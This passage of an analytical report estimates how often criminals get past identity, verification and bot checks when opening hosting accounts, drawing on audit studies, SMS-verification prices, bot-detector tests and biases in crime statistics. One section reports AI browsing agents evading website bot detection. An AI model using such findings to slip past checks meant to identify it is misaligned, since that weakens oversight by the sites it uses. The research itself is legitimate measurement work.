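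The argument is also weaker for crimes in which the victim chooses to send the money. A bank may find it harder to reverse a transfer that a swindler persuaded the victim to make, so each mule account is worth more. If the victim pays in cryptocurrency, the transfer is irreversible and the criminal needs no mule to receive it. However, the criminal may still need an account at an exchange that checks identities to convert the money into ordinary currency, and might use a mule for that.

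But a criminal who wants servers may never need to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because some hosts accept it directly. The remaining limit is how much customers or victims will pay in cryptocurrency. In its last months, vDOS was earning about $20,000 a month, almost all of it in Bitcoin. That is enough to rent about 28 graphics chips around the clock at a dollar an hour each.

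## Audit studies, provider interviews and the price of verified accounts

Audit studies record refusals and unanswered requests as well as successes, so researchers can calculate a pass rate directly. One group of political scientists has audited the sale of companies and of bank accounts. Both matter for hosting because a company can rent servers and hold a bank account in its own name, so someone who gets a company without showing identification can deal with hosts as a business.

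### Asking for an anonymous company

Shell companies have no staff and no real business, but they can own property and sign contracts. Specialised agents set them up, often within days and for as little as a few hundred dollars. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants authorities to be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, that depends on whether the agent collected identity documents.

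In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how often agents do this. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. Each email asked what a company would cost, and nearly all asked which identity documents the agent required.

In 22 percent of the replies, the provider asked for no identification. In another 26 percent, the provider asked for some identification, but less than the researchers' standard of a certified copy of a government photo document. About a quarter met that standard, and the rest were refusals. These shares are calculated from a later breakdown in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), which has slightly different totals.

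The pass rate is lower if it includes unanswered emails. In the international sample, which contained few American agents, 8.4 percent of emails led to an offer without identification. If a share *p* of approaches succeeds, a customer needs 1/*p* of them on average, which here is

1 / 0.084 ≈ 12

The researchers call this number the "Dodgy Shopping Count". If the results are independent, 12 emails give a 65 percent chance of at least one offer, and about 35 give a 95 percent chance. Since an email costs almost nothing, even a pass rate of 8 percent hardly hinders a patient buyer.

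Some agents might not have replied because they found the customer suspicious. To test this, the researchers wrote again to the agents that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90 percent ignored that email too, so most of the silence had little to do with how risky the customer seemed.

### What changed the agents' answers

The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some came from countries with a reputation for corruption, and some came from a consultant to Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, a profile that international guidance treats as a sign of terrorist financing. Others mentioned the rules or the penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The table covers the international sample.

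| Email | Number sent | Offer without identification | Certified identification required | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Rules mentioned | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

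Agents offered anonymous companies to customers who looked corrupt about as often as to low-risk ones. They made fewer such offers to supposed terrorist financiers, mostly because fewer agents replied to them. Among the agents that replied, 13 percent offered these customers a company without requiring identification, compared with 16 percent for low-risk customers.

Findley and colleagues' numbers don't really support their conclusion that a significant proportion of agents "can be bribed". When the customer offered extra money, fewer agents demanded certified documents, but fewer also offered to proceed without identification, although that last drop could be chance. Most of the difference was a rise in unanswered emails, so the extra money seems to have put some agents off.

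### Stricter agents in tax havens

A customer had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens to get an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a peer-reviewed analysis, also found that agents in rich countries were significantly less compliant than those in developing countries or tax havens.

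American agents rarely replied, but 41.5 percent of their replies required no identification, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents in a separate American sample asked for certified documents.

Tax havens had been under heavy international pressure to tighten their rules, while the United States didn't regulate these agents at all. Findley, Nielson and Sharman note that several countries that do regulate them had near-perfect records. This suggests that agents check identity when someone supervises them, and few governments supervise hosts. Laws on paper are a weaker guide to what agents do. When Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared an index of each jurisdiction's rules with its agents' behaviour, the rules accounted for about 17 percent of the variation.

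The researchers got offers but bought nothing. Some agents may have asked for a passport after receiving an order, so the pass rate for completed purchases could be lower.

The emails date from around 2011. Findley and colleagues ran a second round in 2020 and 2021 and found that 10 percent of approaches led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7 percent. Demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The researchers used a different list of agents the second time and put little weight on the change. Still, a decade of new ownership rules had produced no visible improvement.

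### Asking banks for an account

For their experiment with banks, the researchers registered 12 real companies and wrote under their own names, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. They asked roughly 5,000 banks three times each, and about 7,000 intermediaries once each, for a corporate account (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021).

Some of the companies came from places with low perceived risk, such as New Zealand, and others from places that regulators associate with corruption or terrorist financing. The companies' stated business ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. The 116 scholars who were asked to predict the results expected banks to react strongly to risk.

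In *Banking bad?*, their summary of the published results, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between risky and harmless companies in how often they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. They also report that the promise of more business made no difference.

A bank that demands full documents from every customer treats risky and harmless companies alike, so insensitivity to risk doesn't prove that a bank is lax. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article by a network of investigative journalists, reports a result that is more useful for judging how easily anonymous customers get through. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that these had to identify the real owner, so any representative's papers would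 apparently have been enough. The institution would still have had an accountable person on file, but possibly not the one who controlled the company.

The results also cover only a minority of banks, because about 75 percent had ignored a harmless email enquiry sent before the experiment. Even when a bank replies, its compliance department may ask much harder questions before the bank opens an account.

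### Why hosts are harder to audit

An audit of hosts would need a different method, because an email asking which documents a host requires would reveal only its stated policy. The actual decision often comes from scoring software at sign-up, so researchers would have to open accounts. To test how hosts treat large orders, they would also have to take some applications through staff review. Signing contracts under an invented name can be a crime, which is one reason the shell-company researchers stopped once they had received offers.

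It is unclear whether anyone has run a large audit study of hosting or cloud companies. Alrwais and colleagues approached two hosts as an invented reseller, and both accepted them. This doesn't establish that the acceptance rate is high, because two hosts would both accept about 5 percent of the time even if only 22 percent of all hosts accepted such applications (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Researchers would need to approach around 400 randomly chosen hosts to estimate the acceptance rate to within five percentage points.

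### What hosts monitor

Interviews give some idea of what happens after sign-up. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) spoke to 24 people at 24 hosting and web-design companies between August 2024 and June 2025 to learn why hosts so often fail to fix security holes that outsiders report.

Hosts that own their machines typically monitor network traffic, memory and other resources, mainly to keep the service running and meet their contracts. They usually discover abuse incidentally, and they often miss a hijacked customer account if it doesn't disrupt the service or use more resources than expected. Stivala and colleagues cite only two companies that actively assessed the security of their customers' systems.

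Almost all the companies said they would remove phishing pages, malware or illegal content once they had evidence of it. Low prices limit how much they can do beyond that. One participant's unit had about 50 people for hundreds of thousands of customers. Another company rented all its servers from another provider and heard about abuse only through that provider. The same kind of chain separated MaxiDed's customers from the hosts.

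These answers help explain why hosts let four in five of the servers on which MaxiDed permitted abuse run to the end of the lease. They suggest that routine monitoring is unlikely to catch a customer who pays and attracts no complaints, unless the account uses far more resources than the host expects.

The interviews covered security reports, so they don't show how strictly these hosts check new customers. The sample also poorly represents companies that sell computing power in large orders. Twelve of the companies offered shared hosting (many websites on one server), eight offered virtual servers and four were web agencies. Nine had fewer than ten employees and only three had more than 1,000. The researchers excluded dedicated servers, the category closest to a rack of graphics chips, because hosts intervene little in them.

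Many of the companies were European, and nine participants came through personal contacts or referrals. The researchers interviewed one person at each company and didn't check the answers. People who agree to an hour-long interview about their work may also be more conscientious than average, in which case typical hosts look for abuse even less than the hosts in this study did.

### Reading a pass rate from a price

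Where researchers can't test a check themselves, the price of getting past it offers an indirect measurement. Suppose a seller spends *c* on each attempt and a share *p* of attempts passes. After *n* attempts, the seller has spent *n* × *c* and has *n* × *p* successes to sell. Each success therefore costs *c*/*p*, and competition should push the price *P* down towards that amount. Rearranging gives

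*p* ≈ *c* / *P*

If an attempt costs 10 cents and the product sells for 30 cents, about one attempt in three passes.

Profit makes this estimate too low. If half of the 30 cents is profit, a success costs the seller only 15 cents, and two attempts in three pass. So if *c* is accurate, the pass rate is at least *c*/*P*. But *c* is often hard to know. A $5 SIM card adds 10 cents to each attempt if it works for sign-ups at 50 websites, but the full $5 if it works only once.

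If a website tightens its check and halves *p*, the price should double. But the price would also double if SIM cards became twice as expensive, or if a rush of buyers let sellers charge more. To isolate the effect of a stricter check, researchers would need daily prices from before and after a known change, and prices for other websites that changed nothing.

### Eight cents in Russia and five dollars in Japan

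Daily prices of this kind now exist for text-message verification, which many websites use to confirm a new user's phone number. Sellers offer to receive the verification codes for other people. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what these sellers charge in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. The platforms include TikTok, Amazon and Spotify, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Min (2025) reported for Euronews that prices start at about 8 cents.

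Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The gaps mostly reflect the cost of obtaining a phone number. If *c* were the same everywhere, British numbers would have to pass 49 times as often as Japanese ones, which is implausible. To explain the differences, the researchers point to the price of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

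If the identification rules are part of the reason, requiring SIM card buyers to identify themselves raises the cost of passing phone checks at every website that accepts those numbers. The added cost is still small for someone renting a server. Even the Japanese price is only about $5, paid once, while MaxiDed's customers paid an extra $10 a month for a small server that permitted abuse. A buyer who can use a number from another country avoids most of the added cost.

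Comparing platforms within one country should work better, because the phone numbers cost the same. A verification with an American number costs around $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X, according to Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts*, a news aggregator's summary. If *c* is the same for both, attempts would succeed about 1/38 as often at WhatsApp as at X. Even if every attempt at X succeeded, fewer than 3 percent of attempts at WhatsApp would.

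The researchers attribute the gap to stricter vetting by messaging apps, and that may explain much of it. But a WhatsApp account is probably also worth more to a scammer, so sellers can charge more. The researchers found that WhatsApp and Telegram prices seem to rise in countries before national elections, presumably because demand rises and not because the apps tighten their checks. If sellers can raise prices when demand rises, the 3 percent estimate for WhatsApp is too low.

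These prices are for passing one phone check. The website may close the new account an hour later, and a cloud company would still test the payment card and limit the number of machines. But because the codes are cheap, a phone check adds little to the cost of trying to open a hosting account.

A large order of computing power involves different costs. Ho and Parks had to persuade cloud companies to raise their limits and let them pay later. For an attempt like that, *c* includes days or weeks of a skilled person's time, and the applicant may lose the account with each refusal. Few people could sell such a service, so even if its price were known, competition might not keep it close to *c*/*p*.

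## Controlled tests of bot detection

Researchers can directly measure the pass rate of checks that try to tell software from people by sending bots (programs that use websites automatically) and counting how many get through. A price gives only an indirect estimate. On a host's sign-up page, these checks are an obstacle to anyone opening accounts in bulk, as PurpleUrchin did, and to an AI agent opening a single account.

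### What a website examines

The visitor's network address shows whether the connection comes from a home, a university or a data centre, and whether anyone has linked the address to abuse. The device fingerprint combines details that any web page can read from the browser, such as the screen size, fonts, time zone and graphics hardware. Early studies cited in *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (2020) found that 83 to 90 percent of devices had a unique fingerprint. But in one of those studies, 37 percent of repeat visitors had more than one fingerprint, so a changed fingerprint doesn't prove that the visitor is a different person.

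Websites also record behaviour, such as typing, scrolling and mouse movement. Finally, they can set a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software, usually a CAPTCHA.

Many websites buy this analysis from specialist companies. *Web Runner 2049* (Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 such services. Typically, a script collects the visitor's fingerprint and sends it to the service, which combines it with the visitor's actions and returns a risk score. The website sets its own thresholds, as merchants do with payment scores, and might show a CAPTCHA to any visitor who scores above 50 out of 100. A website that depends on new customers will accept some bots for the same reason that merchants accept some suspicious payments.

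Residential proxies and anti-detect browsers falsify only the first two signals, the network address and the fingerprint. Criminals sometimes use a fingerprint they stole from a victim along with a password. Neither tool by itself makes software type like a person or solve a CAPTCHA.

### Bots sent by researchers

Amin Azad and colleagues tested ten of the services by running their own bots from a university network and from rented cloud servers. The bots tried to copy 1,000 pages from a website, to log in to the researchers' own accounts from an unfamiliar device and location, and to guess a password 1,000 times.

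More than three quarters of the protected websites stopped the simplest bots. But the most successful tool logged in to the researchers' accounts in 82.5 percent of attempts, and the least successful did so in 40 to 60 percent. A login takes only two requests, so the detection service has little behaviour to analyse.

The network address mattered much more to some services than to others. At one service, seven of eight bots copied all 1,000 pages when run from the university network, but none got beyond 24 pages when run from the cloud. Another service treated the two networks the same. A residential proxy would presumably help a lot against the first service and hardly at all against the second, though the researchers didn't test one.

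They chose the services in 2017, and detection has changed since. More recently, *Bot Detection* (Sarı, 2026), published by the technology research site AIMultiple, measured how often commercial scraping services failed to retrieve pages from about 3,800 websites. Block rates ranged from 6.7 percent on websites using Cloudflare to 46.6 percent on those using Imperva. Many website owners don't mind bots reading public pages, so these rates are weak evidence of how many bots the same detection companies would stop at a sign-up form.

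### Half a million bought visits

*FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested two commercial bot detectors, DataDome and BotD, on traffic bought from 20 sellers who promised realistic visits. The researchers bought traffic because their own bots might have been easier or harder to catch than the ones criminals sell. They gave each seller a different secret link to a test website and ignored every visitor without one, so they knew that all the recorded traffic came from the sellers. The site received 507,080 requests between September and November 2023, and both detectors judged each one.

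DataDome missed 44.56 percent of the requests and BotD missed 52.93 percent. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures, but its results for each seller show that the order given here is correct.) The companies advertised accuracies of 99 and 99.5 percent. Both claims could still be true for ordinary traffic. If these bots made up 2 percent of visits, missing half of them would lower a detector's accuracy by only one percentage point.

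The averages conceal large differences between sellers.

| Seller | Requests | Missed by DataDome | Missed by BotD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 121,500 | 44.0% | 71.6% |
| Third largest | 54,746 | 74.9% | 10.3% |
| Three small sellers combined | 7,060 | 12.8% | 100% |
| One small seller | 4,174 | 4.5% | 0.02% |
| Smallest | 382 | 97.1% | 97.1% |

The two detectors often had different weaknesses, so a website using both would catch much more than a website using only one. Only two sellers got more than 80 percent of their traffic past each detector, and they sent 1 percent of the requests.

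Network addresses made little difference to detection. About 83 percent of the requests came from networks publicly listed as suspicious, and the detectors missed 43 to 53 percent of those requests, roughly the same share as for all traffic.

Venugopalan and colleagues then looked for contradictions within the fingerprints. Visitors claiming to use iPhones reported 83 different screen sizes, although real iPhones have only 12. Almost all of one seller's traffic came from European network addresses, but only 56 percent of it had a European time zone. The researchers turned such contradictions into rules, which raised DataDome's detection rate from 55.44 to 76.88 percent and BotD's from 47.07 to 70.86 percent. Rules derived from four fifths of the requests worked almost as well on the remaining fifth. However, that fifth came from the same sellers, who had not yet had a reason to correct the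 contradictions.

The rules also flagged 3.16 percent of 2,206 requests from students. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants for hosting accounts are bots like these, and the same rates apply. BotD with the extra rules would catch about 35 bots, but the rules would also flag about 30 of the 950 people. A host that blocked everyone flagged would lose almost one customer for each bot it stopped. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead.

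### CAPTCHAs that bots solve faster than people

That solution works only if people pass CAPTCHAs more easily than bots do. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of 1,400 paid participants, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs, with the best published results for bots.

| Task | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Bots' time (seconds) | Bots' accuracy |
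|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Choosing images (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Reading distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| Sliding a puzzle piece (Geetest) | 28–30 | Unknown | 5.3 | 96% |

The table compares people and bots only indirectly. The bot figures come from earlier papers, which tested attacks on particular versions of each CAPTCHA, and the companies may have changed the CAPTCHAs since. For distorted text, the human figures measure how often participants agreed with each other, and many of their disagreements were only about capital letters. But nothing in the table suggests that a CAPTCHA stops more bots than people.

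CAPTCHAs also drive people away. In a follow-up study, 30 percent of participants (174 of 574) gave up before finishing, even though they were being paid. The study asked participants to solve ten CAPTCHAs, far more than a normal sign-up requires. But in the version that imitated account creation, nearly half of those who gave up did so before solving the first one.

Researchers often note that AI agents can solve CAPTCHAs, but published success rates for recent agents are hard to find, so it is unclear how often they succeed. CAPTCHAs do not stop a criminal who uses the computer himself, as Ho, the impostor at Amazon, presumably did.

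### Looking for anti-detect browsers among real customers

Test websites can't show how much actual crime a detector finds. *Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) applied a detector for anti-detect browsers to about 205,000 logged-in sessions at a large financial company over four and a half months of 2023. The company wanted an answer within a tenth of a second, using less than a kilobyte of data per user. These limits ruled out the most detailed fingerprints, so the detector only checked whether a browser's type and version matched what it reported.

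It flagged 897 sessions, and the company linked 2 percent of them to an account takeover, in which a criminal uses a customer's stolen login. The rate for all sessions was 0.43 percent. Flagged sessions were almost five times as likely as sessions overall to be linked to fraud, and those with the highest risk scores were almost 14 times as likely.

The same percentages imply that the detector found very little of the fraud. Across all 205,000 sessions there were about

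205,000 × 0.0043 ≈ 880

linked to a takeover, and the flagged group contained about 897 × 0.02 ≈ 18 of them. The detector flagged roughly 2 percent of the sessions it was meant to find.

The detector did much better in the laboratory, where it recognised 41 of 53 visits (77 percent) from four anti-detect browsers. Many account thieves may not use these browsers. The detector also wasn't designed to catch criminals who use a genuine browser, or the more sophisticated anti-detect browsers, which imitate another browser completely. The study can't separate these explanations for the gap, but either way a high detection rate for a tool is a poor guide to the share of criminals a company will catch.

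### Recognising AI agents by how they type

AI browsing agents operate an ordinary browser on a user's behalf, so a fingerprint may not distinguish them from human users. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, on three tasks on a test website: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Each agent made about 1,000 runs, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

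The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether each session came from a person or an agent, and which agent it was. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither, was 0.82 with device fingerprints alone and 0.9994 with behaviour alone. People typed more slowly and less regularly than the agents. They also moved the mouse in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each click target.

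A website probably couldn't match that result. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. In some of these errors, the classifier may have confused one agent with another, which wouldn't matter to a website that only needs to detect software. Adding fingerprints brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the local agents ran on the same few computers throughout, so the classifier may have relied partly on recognising those computers.

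The test data for the main result also included only about 109 human sessions. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3 percent, similar to the rate for the consistency rules. The agents also weren't trying to hide, and Wang and colleagues expect agents to become more humanlike and harder to detect.

The researchers also turned on the AI-blocking settings in Cloudflare's free plan and sent the agents to the website again. Cloudflare fully blocked one of the seven, Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it identifies itself, as it is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare's paid products may block more agents, but many small websites rely on the free plan.

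### When some bots are welcome

Blocking agents that identify themselves gives other agents a reason not to identify themselves. Websites have begun to offer alternatives. A website can publish rules for bots in a robots.txt file, admit named agents while blocking others, or charge AI bots for access through Cloudflare's "pay per crawl". With a newer system called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that other software can't easily impersonate it. All of these measures are voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as not using Web Bot Auth.

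Some agents don't declare themselves, and researchers are trying to work out their origin from their traffic. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tries to distinguish agents by their network traffic and behaviour, and *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify the language model behind an agent from its actions alone. A website could use such methods to admit some agents and refuse others.

But a host can identify the visiting agent or model without knowing who will be responsible for the account. Even a valid signature may identify only the company that operates the agent, and the host then depends on that company to know its customer. MaxiDed's upstream providers similarly depended on the merchants who rented from them to know their own customers.

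Hosts also have good reasons to accept automation. Many customers manage their servers with software, and hosts provide interfaces for it. A host that refused every bot would turn away a small company whose agent opens an account and pays the bill, but would still admit Ho, who was human and a worse customer. Bot detection doesn't give a host the evidence about payment and responsibility that it needs to decide whether to allow an account.

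### Ten checks in a row

Most of these experiments measure the miss rate for a single request or session, while a hosting customer has to sign up and then keep logging in. If ten checks each miss 50 percent of bots, and the results are independent, the share of bots that passes all ten is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. If the same trait decides every check, a bot that passes once passes every time, and about half get through all ten.

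The bought traffic gives an idea of which case is more realistic. Suppose each seller's bots keep the miss rate they had in the experiment. If *w* is a seller's share of the requests and *m* its miss rate, the share of all bots that would pass ten checks is the sum over the 20 sellers:

*P* = *w*₁*m*₁¹⁰ + *w*₂*m*₂¹⁰ + … + *w*₂₀*m*₂₀¹⁰

By this calculation, about 4 percent of bots would pass BotD ten times, compared with 0.17 percent if every request had the same independent 52.93 percent chance of passing. For DataDome, the figures are about 2 percent and 0.03 percent. About a third of the bots that would pass BotD ten times come from the three small sellers it never caught, although those sellers sent only 1.4 percent of the requests. The 4 and 2 percent estimates are probably too low, because bots from the same seller may also differ in how easily they pass.

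The page-copying tests by Amin Azad and colleagues come even closer to the case where one trait decides whether a bot gets through. The researchers ran 46 combinations of bot, network and detection service on their own website. The bot copied all 1,000 pages in 26 of these, and the service stopped it within 24 pages in the other 20. If every request had carried the same small risk of being blocked, the stops would have been spread across all 1,000 pages. One of the three services never blocked anything, but the other two still show the same pattern, with 12 complete runs and 20 early stops.

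Some checks get harder to pass with repetition because they count attempts. In the password-guessing tests, one service stopped every bot after five attempts, whichever tool the researchers used. Another stopped four of the five bots run from the university network, after 240 to 405 attempts. For a hosting account, the closest equivalents are usage limits and unpaid bills, since usage and debt also build up over time.

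A host's checks are more independent of each other when they rely on different evidence. If a bot check missed half of attempts and an independent card check let through 31 percent, as the British figures suggest, about 16 percent (0.5 × 0.31) would pass both. The real share may be somewhat higher because payment processors, like bot checks, look at the device. Adding a card check therefore reduces the pass rate far more than repeating the same bot check at every login.

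Detectors also change. Kalantari and colleagues found that their detector needed retraining after about three and a half months because of new browser versions. BotD had missed all the traffic from three sellers, but after Venugopalan and colleagues added their rules, it caught between 60 and 84 percent of each seller's traffic. An update could similarly expose many copies of one AI agent, since agents tend to have much more uniform fingerprints than people, according to *A Whole New World* (2025). An account that has passed a detector once may keep passing until the next update, which could then expose many similar accounts on the same day.

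## What the criminal record leaves out

Nobody knows how many criminals have tried to rent a server under a false name. Nearly all the attempts recorded in court files and takedowns are ones that succeeded and that someone later noticed. In the bot detection tests, by contrast, the researchers knew how many visits they had sent or bought.

### Ten cases from a thousand attempts or a hundred thousand

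Suppose criminals make *n* attempts to open accounts over some period, a share *p* of the attempts passes the checks, and someone discovers a share *d* of the successes. On average, the number of recorded cases is

*n* × *p* × *d*

This is a count over the whole period, unlike *N* = *a* × *p* × *T*, which gives the accounts running at one time.

If *d* is 2 percent, a record of ten cases fits two very different histories:

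1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10

100,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 10

Suppose criminals opened 500 accounts. If they made 1,000 attempts, the checks let half of the applicants through, and a newcomer would need two tries on average. If they made 100,000 attempts, the checks stopped 199 out of 200, and a newcomer would need 200 tries. The harm to victims could be the same in both cases, and neither the next applicant nor the host could tell from the criminal record how many attempts were made.

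The discovery rate is usually unknown too. If every success came to light, 20 attempts with half passing would also produce ten cases.

A rise in cases is just as ambiguous, because criminals may be trying more often, getting past checks more often or being noticed more often. Much of the jump in known PurpleUrchin accounts, for example, probably came from Unit 42 gaining access to the group's files.

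An empty record is weak evidence as well. If criminals succeed 50 times and each success has a 2 percent chance of discovery, the chance that nobody discovers any of them is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

It takes about 150 successes before an empty record becomes unlikely, at around 5 percent.

Recorded cases still show the minimum that criminals have achieved. At least one impostor got $5.2 million of computing power from a large cloud company, regardless of how many others failed or went unnoticed.

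### Missing failures and missing successes

Records can leave out failures as well as successes. If *e* is the share of failed attempts that someone records, the pass rate calculated from the record is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *e*)

This equals the true rate *p* only if failures and successes are equally likely to be recorded. Suppose a check lets through 20 percent of attempts, and 2 percent of those successes are discovered. Court files contain no failures, so *e* is zero and the apparent pass rate is 100 percent. If a host logs every refusal, *e* is 1 and the pass rate in its own files appears to be 0.5 percent. Missing failures make a check look weaker than it is, and undiscovered successes make it look stronger.

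Providers are also more likely to discover large accounts than small ones. Suppose criminals open 900 small accounts and 100 large ones, and providers discover 1 percent of the small ones and half of the large ones. The record then contains 9 small accounts and 50 large ones, so large accounts make up about 85 percent of the known cases but only 10 percent of all the accounts criminals opened.

The effect on estimates of how long accounts survive is harder to predict. Long-lived accounts have more time to attract attention, so they are overrepresented among known cases. But discovery usually ends an account, so a known account has often had a shorter life than a similar one that nobody noticed.

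### Why snapshots favour long-lived servers

A researcher who scans the internet on one day gets a snapshot of the servers running at that moment. Suppose criminals start 100 servers every day, of which 90 last one day and 10 last 30 days. The average lifetime is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 days

On any given day, however, 90 of the short-lived servers are running alongside 300 of the long-lived ones, which have accumulated over the past month. The average lifetime of the servers in the snapshot is

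(90 × 1 + 300 × 30) / 390 ≈ 23 days

or six times the true average. If the researcher records only how long each server has been running so far, the average is about half of that, or 12 days, which is still three times too high.

The snapshot correctly describes the servers that are up today, but it overstates how long a new server will last on average. To correct this, the researcher can follow every server in the snapshot until it shuts down, and count a server that lasted 30 days one thirtieth as much as a server that lasted one day. In the example, this gives the true average of 3.9 days. MaxiDed's records didn't need the correction because they listed every lease, including the short ones.

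Criminal activity often has this mix of short and long durations. Of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, 39 percent lasted up to a week and another 17 percent lasted one to two weeks, according to the company's *Digital Defense Report* (2025). The other 44 percent or so lasted longer. These were break-ins at companies, not server rentals, but a snapshot of either at a single moment would overrepresent the long ones.

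### Security companies and police

Security companies publish much of the evidence on cybercrime, but each mostly sees the attacks that its own products or staff handle. An email-security company's logs will be full of email attacks, as Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) points out.

For example, the share of attacks that began with deception differs widely between samples in Microsoft's report. Among the break-ins the company's incident responders investigated, 28 percent began with phishing or other deception and 18 percent with unpatched web systems. In alerts from another Microsoft team, deception accounted for 82 percent of the attacks and software vulnerabilities for 1 percent. Perhaps companies call in the responders mainly for serious break-ins, while the alerts also cover attacks that never got far. Both sets of percentages could be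 accurate for their samples, but neither describes attacks in general.

Definitions also change the figures. The 2025 report gave 28 percent, but for the same year the 2026 edition gives phishing a share of only 7 percent, judging by Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). The lower figure presumably excludes other kinds of deception. Comparing the 28 percent with the 2026 figure of 23 percent would suggest that phishing had declined, whereas Microsoft reports that it more than tripled.

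Security companies and police have an interest in reporting large numbers, while a cloud company has reason to keep quiet about the fraud it missed, so the published figures can be too high or too low. Police also announce a seizure on the day it happens, before anyone can tell whether the service will return.

### What criminals advertise and what they sell

Researchers can count criminals' adverts without help from police or companies, but Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) argues that such counts are poor evidence of how much money changes hands. The paper examines studies of open chat channels where people offered stolen card numbers, bank passwords and criminal services. The studies recorded enormous numbers of offers, but none confirmed a sale.

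Symantec, a security company, had added up the asking prices of all the card numbers it saw on such channels and got $163 million. It then assumed that each card would produce $350 of fraud, the median in a survey of victims, and put the potential value at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio assumed instead that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money:

$163 million × 0.25 × 2 ≈ $82 million

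They considered even this a high estimate, and it is about a sixty-fifth of Symantec's.

Many of the offers were also worthless. In one study, 22 percent of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a simple arithmetic test that every genuine card number passes. Herley and Florêncio used prices to estimate how many sellers were cheats. Suppose banks stop 90 percent of fraud, so that a working card is worth $35 to a buyer, and cards sell for $3.50. If a share *q* of the cards comes from cheats and the buyer wants to double the money, then

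$35 × (1 − *q*) = 2 × $3.50

which gives *q* = 0.8. Four out of five cards would be fakes. The result depends heavily on the assumed profit, and a buyer who insisted on making five times the outlay would imply that only half were fakes.

When sellers cheat buyers, asking prices make a check look more porous than it is. If sellers advertise verified accounts at 30 cents and four in five never deliver, each working account costs the buyer an average of $1.50.

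The argument fits open channels better than established shops. Herley and Florêncio doubted that even a quarter of the goods on offer were sold, but Brian's Club later sold about 40 percent of its stock, perhaps because its refunds had reduced the problem of trust. On the other hand, counting MaxiDed's abuse-permitting listings as sales would have given a figure that was wrong by a factor of five.

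### Loss estimates that depend on one or two people

Estimates of what cybercrime costs often come from surveys, and Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) explains why a few answers can decide the result. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million. Each respondent then stands for 200,000 people, and one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds

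$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

to the national total.

A 2006 survey of nearly 5,000 people for the US Federal Trade Commission produced an estimate of $15.6 billion for identity theft, after analysts excluded two respondents' answers as implausible. Including those answers would have added $37.3 billion. The commission's estimates were $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008, so either identity theft fell by two thirds and then recovered, or the surveys were very unreliable.

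Survey errors mostly push the estimated total loss up. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so a respondent who forgets a $500 loss removes only $500, while one who invents a loss can add any amount. The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent invent a loss, half of the reported losses could be invented. Victims may also be more willing to respond. If they are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey will overstate the share of victims about fivefold.

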